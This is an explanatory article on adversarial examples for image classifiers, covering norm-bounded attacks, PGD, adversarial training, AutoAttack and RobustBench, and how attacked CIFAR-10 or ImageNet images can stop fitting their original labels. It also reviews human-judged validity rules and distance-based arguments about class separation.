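# Invalid adversarial examples: when norm-bounded attacks change an image so that its original label no longer fits

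## Norm-bounded attacks and how robust accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make such a program answer wrongly. In image classification, the term usually refers more narrowly to an ordinary photograph with a small, calculated change to its pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build classifiers that withstand such changes. They measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. A label counts as correct if it matches the one the picture had before the attack. An adversarial image is invalid when that original label no longer fits.

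### Images as lists of numbers

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 images in ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Models are trained on 50,000 of the images and tested on the other 10,000, which include 1,000 from each class. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The data file stores each number as a byte, from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A photograph is therefore represented as a list x of 3,072 numbers with a label y, the original label.

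An attack adds a second list of 3,072 numbers, the perturbation δ, and hands the classifier x + δ. A norm expresses the size of δ as a single number. Two norms matter here:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, while the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 8/255, so each value may move up or down by about 3% of its range. For example, a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may become anything from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values may change by the full 8/255 at once, which gives an ℓ2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

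Some studies limit the ℓ2 norm instead, commonly to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This limit allows an attacker to change every value in the image equally by only 2.3 steps out of 255, or to change a single value by half its range. The ℓ∞ bound rules out such a large change to a single value but allows a small change to every value.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how changes of 3% can overturn a classifier's answer. The model multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε, every change increases the total. With n values and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε × n × m, which for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is about 96 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same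 strength mostly cancels out, and if the weights are all of similar size, it typically shifts the total by less than twice the size of a single weight. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network the attacker has no single list of weights to read off, and has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that is low when the model is confident in the original label and high when it is not. It also needs the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it would increase the loss and how steeply. The same software that trains the network computes this gradient. (The attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to the loss with its sign flipped.)

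Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search from a random point inside the bound. Each round then has three parts. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image and keeps only its signs, plus or minus. Next, every pixel value moves by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign. Finally comes the projection: any value that has strayed more than ε from the clean image goes back to the edge of the allowed range. In one line,

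δ(new) = clip to [−ε, ε] of ( δ + α × sign of the gradient of the loss at x + δ ),

with a further clip so that no pixel value leaves the scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose an image has only two values, 100 and 200 on the byte scale, and the attack has a bound of 8 and a step of 2. The random start is δ = (+5, −3), so the attacked image begins as (105, 197). The gradients are as follows.

| Round | Gradient | Signs | δ after the step | δ after projection | Image |
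|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −1.7) | (+, −) | (+7, −5) | (+7, −5) | (107, 195) |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.2) | (+, −) | (+9, −7) | (+8, −7) | (108, 193) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.6) | (+, +) | (+10, −5) | (+8, −5) | (108, 195) |

In round 1 the second gradient is four times as steep as the first, yet both values move by 2. An ℓ∞ bound limits each value separately, so moving one less would not let the other move more. The first value reaches its limit in round 2 and stays there. The second reverses direction in round 3 because its gradient changes sign at the new position. On the byte scale, the final change has an ℓ∞ norm of 8 and an ℓ2 norm of √(64 + 25), about 9.4.

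Running PGD for a single round from the clean image, with a step of size ε, gives the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. More rounds make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

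### Adversarial training

The same search can also serve as a training method. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training adjusts them to make the loss small on the worst image within the bound:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here f_θ is the network and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, each training step computes new attacks on a batch of training images against the current network, then updates the network on the attacked images with their original labels.

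Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. Their network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. Under a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 45.8%. Small networks did much worse, and some gave every image the same label. The method has changed little since then, but the scale of training has grown. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 and trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images. In the literature, "a robust model" usually means a network trained in this way.

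### The formula, AutoAttack and RobustBench

For N test images, robust accuracy is

(1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy counts an image as an error if even one perturbation within the bound makes the model misclassify it. This includes any image that the model misclassifies without an attack, because δ = 0 lies within the bound.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. If pixel values can change only in steps of 1/255, a typical CIFAR-10 image has about 17 to the power of 3,072 neighbours within 8/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.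 The result is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack might have caused the network to misclassify some of those images.

A weak attack can therefore make a fragile model look strong, and for years many published defences benefited from this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the trouble to PGD itself. Its fixed step size suits some models and not others. Its usual loss, the cross-entropy, also has a blind spot: when a model puts nearly 100% of its confidence on one label, the gradient rounds to zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. Their remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

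- a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same search with a loss that does not depend on how confident the model is overall, aimed in turn at the nine likeliest wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

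AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. On 49 published models whose output involves no randomness, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model still classified 79.67% of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack alone, but only 40.22% under all four attacks.

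In a small trial run in the *RobustBench* software package, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack 50 test images with only the first two kinds of search. The model labels 46 of the clean images correctly. The first attack makes it mislabel 19 of those, and the second makes it mislabel one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 of the 50 images correctly labeled, a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% with the full AutoAttack on the whole test set, so 50 images are too few for a reliable estimate.

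RobustBench, which the same group launched in 2020, is a public leaderboard built on this procedure. Its maintainers rerun AutoAttack on submitted models, and if an outside researcher finds an attack that lowers a model's accuracy further, they list that score too. They exclude models that have zero gradients, answer at random or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these designs often hinder the attack without making the model much harder to fool. The budgets are fixed at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 adversarially trained models across four of the leaderboard's tracks, 98 of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network listed there for comparison labels 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial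 examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still rely on AutoAttack and the leaderboard for their robustness scores.

### The assumption behind the score

The formula compares the model's answer on x + δ with y, but y is the label of x. If a model answers "dog" for an altered photograph of a cat, the formula records an error whatever the altered photograph now looks like. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write out the condition that this scoring needs. They imagine an oracle O, an ideal judge that returns the true class of any image, or a "garbage class" if the image has none. The score makes sense if

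O(x + δ) = O(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This is the label-preservation assumption. Adversarial training depends on it just as much, because it trains the network to give the original label to every image within the bound.

In principle, researchers could drop the norm and call any image x* that an attacker produces an adversarial example when f(x*) ≠ O(x*). But consulting the oracle O in practice means asking people. Goodfellow (2018) says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field settled on norms because putting a human in the loop for every attacked image is "slow and expensive". AutoAttack makes different images for each model, so checking the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel counted could mean labelling up to 980,000 pictures, and training would require hundreds of millions. Checking a norm takes one subtraction per pixel value, so the evaluator instead copies the label from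 the nearest picture that already has one. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors had described adversarial training as learning from a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers as much of the space of images as it can. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the bound is meant to keep the change invisible. He prefers ℓ∞ for a related reason, which he illustrates with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 readable and has an ℓ2 norm of 4.8, but the closest 4 and 9 he found in the data are only 2.83 apart in that norm. An ℓ2 bound large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow a change of digit. In the ℓ∞ norm, the noise measures 0.3, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits.

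*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objects that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes within a norm bound. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video or re-film it from a screen. Either changes the video hugely in any norm, but viewers will still watch the fight. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends the bound as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. That is a fair defence of the bound as a minimum test, but it assumes that the original labels still fit the perturbed images.

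Whether an attacked image still fits its original label depends on the bound, ε. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, yet an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a bound of 0.7. The usual bound, 8/255, is about a sixteenth of 0.5. Croce and colleagues took their bounds from the existing literature and assumed that "the true label should stay the same" within them. The standard evaluation doesn't have a person look at the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed some of them to people, and found images that no longer fitted their original labels.

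## What makes an adversarial image invalid

Judging whether an image still fits its label requires knowing what the image shows, which in theory the oracle O determines. Tramèr and colleagues use ⊥ as the oracle's output for an image with no recognisable class, so for CIFAR-10 the oracle has eleven possible outputs, one more than a classifier has. They also assume that the oracle agrees with the dataset about every clean image, so that O(x) = y.

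The oracle has to cover images unlike any in the dataset. An attacked photograph is no longer a natural one, but people can usually still tell what is in it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives this as one reason to distinguish its "ground-truth classifier" from the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the data. In experiments, the oracle is a group of people and a rule for combining their answers.

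### The definition

An attacked image x + δ is invalid if

O(x + δ) ≠ y.

The condition does not mention the model, so an image is valid or invalid whatever label a classifier gives it. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, wanted terms with exactly this property. They take the set S(x) of all images within the norm bound around x and split it in two:

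oracle-invariant set: OI(x) = the images x′ in S(x) with O(x′) = O(x)

oracle-sensitive set: OS(x) = the images x′ in S(x) with O(x′) ≠ O(x)

If the dataset's label is right, OS(x) contains exactly the invalid images that an attacker could reach from x. The label-preservation assumption means that OS(x) is empty for every test image. Addepalli and colleagues accepted this assumption for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and expected labels to change only at larger bounds. In their account, an ideal model gives the original label throughout OI(x) and the oracle's new label in OS(x). They do not specify what the model should do with images to which no label applies.

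Bartoldson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invalid image. A deceptive image appears to show a different class, so O(x + δ) is one of the other nine labels. Their examples include a cat that now looks like a bird and a horse that now looks like a dog. An ambiguous image shows no clearly recognisable class, so O(x + δ) = ⊥. One participant in their study described an attack "blurring part of the object/class into the background". In practice, they count an image as deceptive when the attacked model and a majority of people choose the same wrong label. This test is narrower than the definition, because a horse image that most people saw as a dog and the model labelled "frog" would be deceptive but fail the test.

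Telling the two kinds apart means asking whether there is anything to recognise and, if so, what it is. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) asked 349 people online whether an altered picture was a digit, and then which digit. For *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that answer questions about videos, three annotators checked 200 video questions after the researchers had added adversarial noise. They found 98.5% still answerable, and 99.5% of those kept their original answer, which works out at three ambiguous cases and one changed answer.

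### Scoring when the oracle's answer changes

If a model correctly labels a photograph of a cat, an attack on that photograph may change the model's answer, the oracle's answer, both, or neither.

| | Model still answers "cat" | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle still answers "cat" | Model is right; scored as correct | Model is wrong; scored as an error |
| Oracle no longer answers "cat" | Model's label is out of date; scored as correct | Scored as an error, even if the model's new answer matches the oracle's |

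The scoring works as long as the oracle still labels the image "cat", because a model that keeps its answer is correct and one that changes it has misclassified an ordinary adversarial example.

If the change makes the picture look like a dog, a model that still answers "cat" is wrong, but the score counts it as robust. Tramèr and colleagues call such a picture an invariance adversarial example. AutoAttack searches only for perturbations that change the model's answer, so they had to construct these pictures by other means. Their definition excludes pictures for which the oracle returns ⊥, because the model then has no correct label to give.

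If the model changes its answer to "dog", it correctly agrees with the oracle but is marked wrong. If it answers "frog", it is wrong, but it is marked wrong for not matching the original label, which is also wrong. If nobody can recognise anything in the image, the model is marked correct only if it gives the original label, even though people can no longer see that object there.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the problem to how researchers judge a model's answer on an attacked input. A researcher can compare that answer with the model's answer on the original input, the original input's true class, or the attacked input's true class. The three comparisons agree if the model classified the original input correctly and small changes never alter the true class. Robust accuracy uses the original input's true class, but Diochnos and colleagues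 recommend using the attacked input's true class.

Suppose that inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and that the true label is "yes" if three particular bits are all 1 and "no" otherwise. Suppose also that a model has learned this rule perfectly and that an attacker may flip one bit. The three bits have eight possible settings. Flipping any of the three changes 111 from "yes" to "no", and a single flip can turn 011, 101 or 110 into 111. The attacker can therefore change the true label of half of all inputs, and the model's answer changes with it. The model's robust accuracy is 50% when scored against the original labels and 100% when scored against the true labels of the changed inputs.

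*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) offers another remedy, which is to count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, keeps the original class. This no longer penalizes a model for changing its answer when the reference classifier does, but it also overlooks the error of a model that still answers "cat" when the image has become a dog. Comparing the model's answer with the new true class would handle both cases correctly, but researchers usually have no labels for the altered inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. That paper uses the original labels for its own measurements.

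### Neighbouring cases

Some clean photographs have the wrong label or are too unclear for anyone to identify. For these, O(x + δ) ≠ y even when δ = 0, so the attack did not cause the mismatch. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat" and still looks like a dog after the attack, it belongs to the oracle-invariant set even though its label never fitted. To isolate the attack's effect, researchers have to show people the clean image too.

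Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) included this check in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*. They altered pictures from an image-generating network, so they could not assume the starting labels were correct. Five judges voted on each unaltered picture, and only those who accepted it judged the altered version. In a typical run, the judges saw about 192 unaltered pictures and rejected about 53. The participants in Bartoldson and colleagues' study also labelled the clean versions, but the study's rule for validity depends only on the attacked ones. A photograph that was illegible before the attack could therefore count as invalid.

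"Fooling images" are patterns that people cannot recognise but that a network classifies with high confidence. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) recounts how Nguyen and colleagues produced them with an evolutionary search. These patterns did not start as labelled photographs, so they have no original label that could stop fitting. Borji's own images do start as photographs, and they turn into coloured noise while the model's prediction stays the same. But on CIFAR-10 the changes reach an ℓ2 norm of about 16, roughly nine times the maximum that the 8/255 bound allows, so the standard test would never produce them.

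An image can also be invalid in a purely technical sense, if a pixel value falls outside the permitted range. PGD prevents this by clipping pixel values in each iteration, but clipping does not ensure that an image labeled "cat" still shows a cat.

An adversarial image can be visibly changed and still be valid. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used a bound of 32/255 on ImageNet photographs. The noise was easy to see, but people with unlimited viewing time generally still named the original class.

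Validity, as defined here, requires only that the image still belong to its original class. Some studies use a stricter test. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators judged whether the attacked image still showed the "same item" as the original, and were told to allow for extra or missing accessories. An attack that replaced one cat with another would keep the label but could fail that test.

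### Judges who disagree or guess

Judges disagree, and each study has its own rule for turning their votes into a verdict. Suppose four judges look at an attacked photograph of a cat, and two see a cat while two see a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues would call the image valid, because they accept two correct answers out of four. Dunn and colleagues would not, because they require a majority for the original class. Tramèr and colleagues would consider the class unchanged, because they require more than 70% of judges to agree on a new label.

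*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) would exclude the picture as ambiguous. It proposes a contest in which attackers may submit any picture to a model that tells birds from bicycles. At least three judges look at each submission, and it counts only if all of them answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and must not be a toy or a painting. Defenders can appeal to a review board.

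These rules look inconsistent partly because the attacker has to prove something different under each. In the contest, the attacker must show that a picture clearly has a class, while for Tramèr and colleagues the attacker must show that the class has changed. A doubtful picture counts against the attacker in both cases, but that doesn't establish whether the picture is valid or invalid.

A correct answer can also be a guess. Bartoldson and colleagues required their four judges, three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4, to choose one of the ten classes for every image. The judges could not give the oracle's eleventh answer, ⊥, so they rated their confidence as low or high instead. People who reported low confidence were still often right. Luck explains some of this. If all four judges chose at random, at least two would pick the original label about 5% of the time. Other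 guesses may rest on real traces of the object, or on a background that makes some classes more likely than others. The study therefore accepts one correct answer if a person gave it with high confidence, and otherwise requires two. Borji's test for human participants includes a "cannot tell" button, which is closer to ⊥.

### A glance and a long look

Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on attacked photographs than on clean ones, and many mistook one attacked spider for a snake. With photographs of cats and dogs and photographs of vegetables, they also made clearly more mistakes than when the same noise was added upside down, so the loss of image quality alone does not explain the extra mistakes.

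The researchers conclude that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class, because people without a time limit generally still saw the original class. Their oracle is therefore a person with unlimited viewing time. Some choice of viewing conditions is necessary, because if the true class were whatever people answered under any conditions, no picture could fool anyone.

It is harder to decide how to treat an attacked photograph of a cat if people see a dog in it however long they look. Under the definition of invalidity, the oracle judges what the picture shows, whatever was in front of the camera. A classifier receives only the picture, so if every careful viewer sees a dog in it, there is little basis for answering "cat", and it seems unreasonable to count "dog" as an error. The opposing view is that these viewers are wrong, because the camera was pointed at a cat and the attack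 did not change the cat. Elsayed and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that fooling people without a time limit would call for "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

### Several objects in one photograph

The oracle as defined so far returns one answer, which suits CIFAR-10, where most pictures show a single object. ImageNet photographs tend to contain more objects. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked photographs from 20 ImageNet classes with up to ten very small steps, which cut a network's accuracy from 77% to 8%. They showed each attacked photograph and the network's new answer to five online workers, and asked whether that class was "relevant" to the picture. The workers agreed with 22% of the network's predictions.

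That figure doesn't measure how many images were invalid, because the workers judged only whether the new label fitted, not whether the old one had stopped fitting. In one example, the network changed its answer from "jeep" to "ambulance" for a vehicle with a red cross on it, and both labels are defensible. Workers also accepted well over half of the same network's mistakes on unattacked photographs. Much of the 22% probably comes from attacks that pushed the network towards a second label that already fitted the original image.

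A more general oracle would return a set of classes. An attacked image would then be invalid if y is not in the set O(x + δ), and a model would be right if its answer is in the set. A model could therefore be right to give a label other than y even when the image is valid, which is impossible when the oracle returns only one class. The jeep image, for example, is valid and "ambulance" is an acceptable answer, but ordinary scoring counts that answer as an error.

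### A matter of degree

Attacks can leave a picture partway between two classes. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse after two attacks. After the ten-step attack used in training, it could pass for a horse, a dog or a blend of the two. After AutoAttack, which is stronger, people no longer agreed that it was a horse. Elsayed and colleagues attacked a picture of a cat that already resembled a dog, with bounds from 8/255 to 40/255. Even at 8/255, the cat looked more like a dog than it did in the original.

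A natural measure of validity is the share of people who would give the attacked image its original label, compared with the share for the clean image. A fall from 95% to 60% is a real loss of validity, even though most people still choose "cat". The share alone does not explain the loss, because 50% could mean that everyone hesitates between cat and dog or that half the judges are sure of each. Confidence ratings are needed to tell these cases apart.

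Robust accuracy counts each image as either correct or incorrect, so each image must be judged either valid or invalid. Researchers choose the voting cut-off for this judgment, and a stricter cut-off for validity will make more images invalid even though the images haven't changed. A count of invalid images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the voting rule.

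## Whether another class can lie within the norm bound

An attack can make an image invalid only if some picture within the norm bound no longer fits the original label, whatever rule the judges follow. A well-known argument implies that, on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255, no picture of another class lies within the bound. The argument starts from the distances between photographs, which are several times larger than the bound.

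### Distances between photographs of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the closest training image with a different label. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212, or 54/255. Between test images and training images with different labels, the smallest was 0.220. The two closest training images therefore differ by 54 steps of 1/255 in at least one of their 3,072 values. If an attacker moved each of them the usual 8 steps towards the other, they would still be 38 steps apart.

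Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the measurement in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* and found essentially the same minimum. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the minimum was only 0.067, or 17/255, which is 1/255 more than two attacks of 8/255 could cover together.

Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap makes a perfectly robust classifier possible. Let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all images in class i, and assume that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier measures how far its input is from the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class:

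g(x) = the class i for which dist(x, X⁽ⁱ⁾) is smallest

An unmodified cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is less than r from the cat class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class. A classifier that picks the closest class therefore still labels it a cat. For CIFAR-10, 2r is 54/255, so this classifier would withstand any perturbation smaller than 27/255, which is more than three times the usual bound.

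Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead worked out how many errors every possible classifier must make. Their method compares two classes, such as cats and horses, under an attacker with radius β:

1. Measure the distance between every cat photograph and every horse photograph.
2. Mark each pair that is at most 2β apart. The attacker can turn both photographs of such a pair into the same picture, halfway between them. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two photographs.
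3. Find the largest number of marked pairs that use no photograph twice.

With k photographs in each class and m pairs, every classifier has an error rate of at least m/(2k). If 2,000 cats and 2,000 horses yielded 100 pairs, the minimum would be 2.5%. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best matching between two collections, shows that some classifier achieves this minimum.

For cats and horses in CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 7), the minimum error in the ℓ∞ norm stayed at zero until β reached about 0.2. β is a radius, so this value corresponds to photographs about 0.4 apart. Yang and colleagues searched all ten classes, and the closest pair they found was 0.212 apart. Both photographs in that pair could be changed into the same image at a radius of 0.106.

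Both results show that some classifier could label every measured photograph correctly and keep that label throughout the 8/255 bound, but such a classifier is hard to find. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step attack on about 93% of its training images but on only 43.5% of test images. They conclude that the training methods are at fault, since the data would allow much better results. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that if a robust classifier exists, exponentially many training examples are enough to learn one, but this is of little practical help.

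### What the distances leave open

The label-preservation assumption covers every picture within 8/255 of a photograph, and almost none of those pictures are in any dataset. If the nearest dog photograph is 54/255 from a cat photograph, a change of 54/255 can turn this cat into a dog, but a change of 8/255 might also be enough. The distance to the nearest photograph of another class is only an upper limit on the distance to that class, and supporting the assumption requires a lower limit.

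In a hypothetical example, each image has four values from 0 to 255. People recognise a cat when the last three values are equal, and a dog when they run high, low, high. The first value is part of the background.

| Picture | Values | What people see | ℓ∞ distance from the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | (100, 100, 100, 100) | Cat | 0 |
| Dog photograph | (154, 107, 93, 108) | Dog | 54 |
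| Attacked cat photograph | (100, 107, 93, 108) | Dog | 8 |
| Brighter cat photograph | (130, 130, 130, 130) | Cat | 30 |

The cat and dog photographs are 54 steps apart, as in CIFAR-10, but the whole distance comes from the background. The attacker leaves the background alone and copies the dog's pattern onto the cat, which takes only 8 steps. If the dataset contained only these two photographs, Yang and colleagues' classifier would label the attacked picture "cat", because it is 8 steps from the cat photograph and 54 from the dog photograph. The usual scoring would count that label as correct, although people see a dog.

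The ℓ∞ distance between two images depends only on the value that differs most, and two real photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere, whatever they show. Park and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 test image the label of its nearest training image in the ℓ∞ norm, and by their account about 82% of the labels were wrong, compared with 90% for random guessing. (Their table heads this column "test accuracy", but they discuss the figures as error rates.) The gap of 54 steps therefore seems to reflect general differences between photographs more than differences between cats and dogs.

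Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the whole distribution of images, and that there may be dogs that look like cats that the datasets don't include. However, an attacker can try to create such an image instead of relying on one from a dataset.

### The smallest class-changing perturbation

Tramèr and colleagues define the distance that the argument actually needs. For an image x with label y, the size of the smallest class-changing perturbation is

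ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which O(x + δ) is neither y nor ⊥.

A picture of another class lies within the bound exactly when ε*(x) ≤ ε. In the example, ε*(x) for the cat photograph is at most 8, even though the nearest dog photograph is 54 steps away. The definition leaves out pictures with no recognisable class, so it covers only deceptive images. An attack may need a smaller change than ε*(x) to make an image ambiguous.

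Nobody can compute ε*(x) for a real photograph, because that would require showing people every nearby picture. But a single altered picture that people assign to another class gives an upper limit on it. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) in which ℓ∞ noise of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. That is less than 27/255, which is half of 54/255 and the radius within which Yang and colleagues' classifier is guaranteed to keep its answer. The classifier would therefore keep the old label on attacked photographs that people had assigned to a new class. Tramèr and colleagues add that some published CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at 32/255.

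These bounds are all well above 8/255. The evidence at 8/255 itself is the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, such as the horse that now looks like a dog. If people see another class in these images, then ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for the original photographs, regardless of the distances between photographs. Only human judges can determine how common such photographs are.

### Why a fixed radius fails

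A norm treats all changes of the same size alike, but people do not. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class:

if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

One counterexample is enough to make a distance misaligned. In the four-value example, the brighter cat is 30 steps from the cat photograph and the dog-like picture is 8 steps away, so the ℓ∞ norm is misaligned. Park and colleagues also found counterexamples in CIFAR-10, where some images of the same class are 1.0 apart, the full range of a pixel value, while the closest images of different classes are about 0.21 apart.

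In two ImageNet photographs, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change with a norm of 22. When they added random noise with the same norms to the original photographs, the noise was imperceptible. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet a rule based on the ℓ2 norm treats the two changes alike. Small objects are especially vulnerable because replacing them alters fewer values. If each affected value changes by 0.3, an ℓ2 norm of 19 is enough to alter about 4,000 values, or a patch of about 37 by 37 pixels with three color values per pixel.

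An ℓ∞ bound of a few steps is too small for pasting a pineapple into an image. For this norm, Tramèr and colleagues take an example from Co and colleagues (2018), who used a pattern of size 16/255 to make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print. "Shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class, and random noise of the same size has no meaning to a viewer. This example is weaker than the pineapple because a curtain can have a cat printed on it, so the original label may still fit, and because 16/255 is four times the bound that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

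The general argument starts with an image x at which the distance is misaligned. The closest image of another class, x₂, is at distance ε*(x). Because of the misalignment, there is an image x₁ that belongs to the same class as x but is further from x than x₂ is. Suppose a model is then trained to keep its answer for all changes up to ε.

- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the training does not cover x₁, and the model may mislabel it. The model can be too sensitive.
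- If ε is ε*(x) or larger, the training covers x₂, and a model that succeeds must give x₂ the label of x. The model is too invariant, and x₂ is an invariance-based adversarial example.

For the four-value images, a bound of 5 steps leaves the brighter cat unprotected, and a bound of 30 forces the model to call the dog-like picture a cat. Any bound from 8 to 29 has both problems. Setting a separate bound for each photograph wouldn't solve this, because the problems arise even with a single photograph.

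However, the argument is stronger against large radii than against small ones. A model that is robust at too large a radius has to mislabel x₂, but one that is robust at a small radius doesn't have to mislabel x₁, because it may have learned to recognise brighter cats in some other way. The argument therefore shows that robustness within a norm bound can't be the only goal, though robustness within a cautious bound could still be one of several requirements. Tramèr and colleagues also have experimental evidence that robust digit classifiers keep the original label on altered images that people no longer label that way.

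### A perfectly aligned distance would solve the task

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect distance to replace the norm is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They show that each could be used to construct the other.

First, suppose that someone has an aligned distance. They can then classify a new image by taking one labelled example from each class (ten pictures for CIFAR-10) and copying the label of the closest. If the new image shows a cat, the cat example will be the closest, because alignment means that every cat image is closer to the new image than any image of another class. The label is therefore always right, so an aligned distance is enough to solve the classification task.

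Second, someone who has a perfect classifier f, with f(x) = O(x) for every image, can define dist(x, x′) as 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and as 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because images of the same class are at distance 0 and images of different classes are at distance 1.

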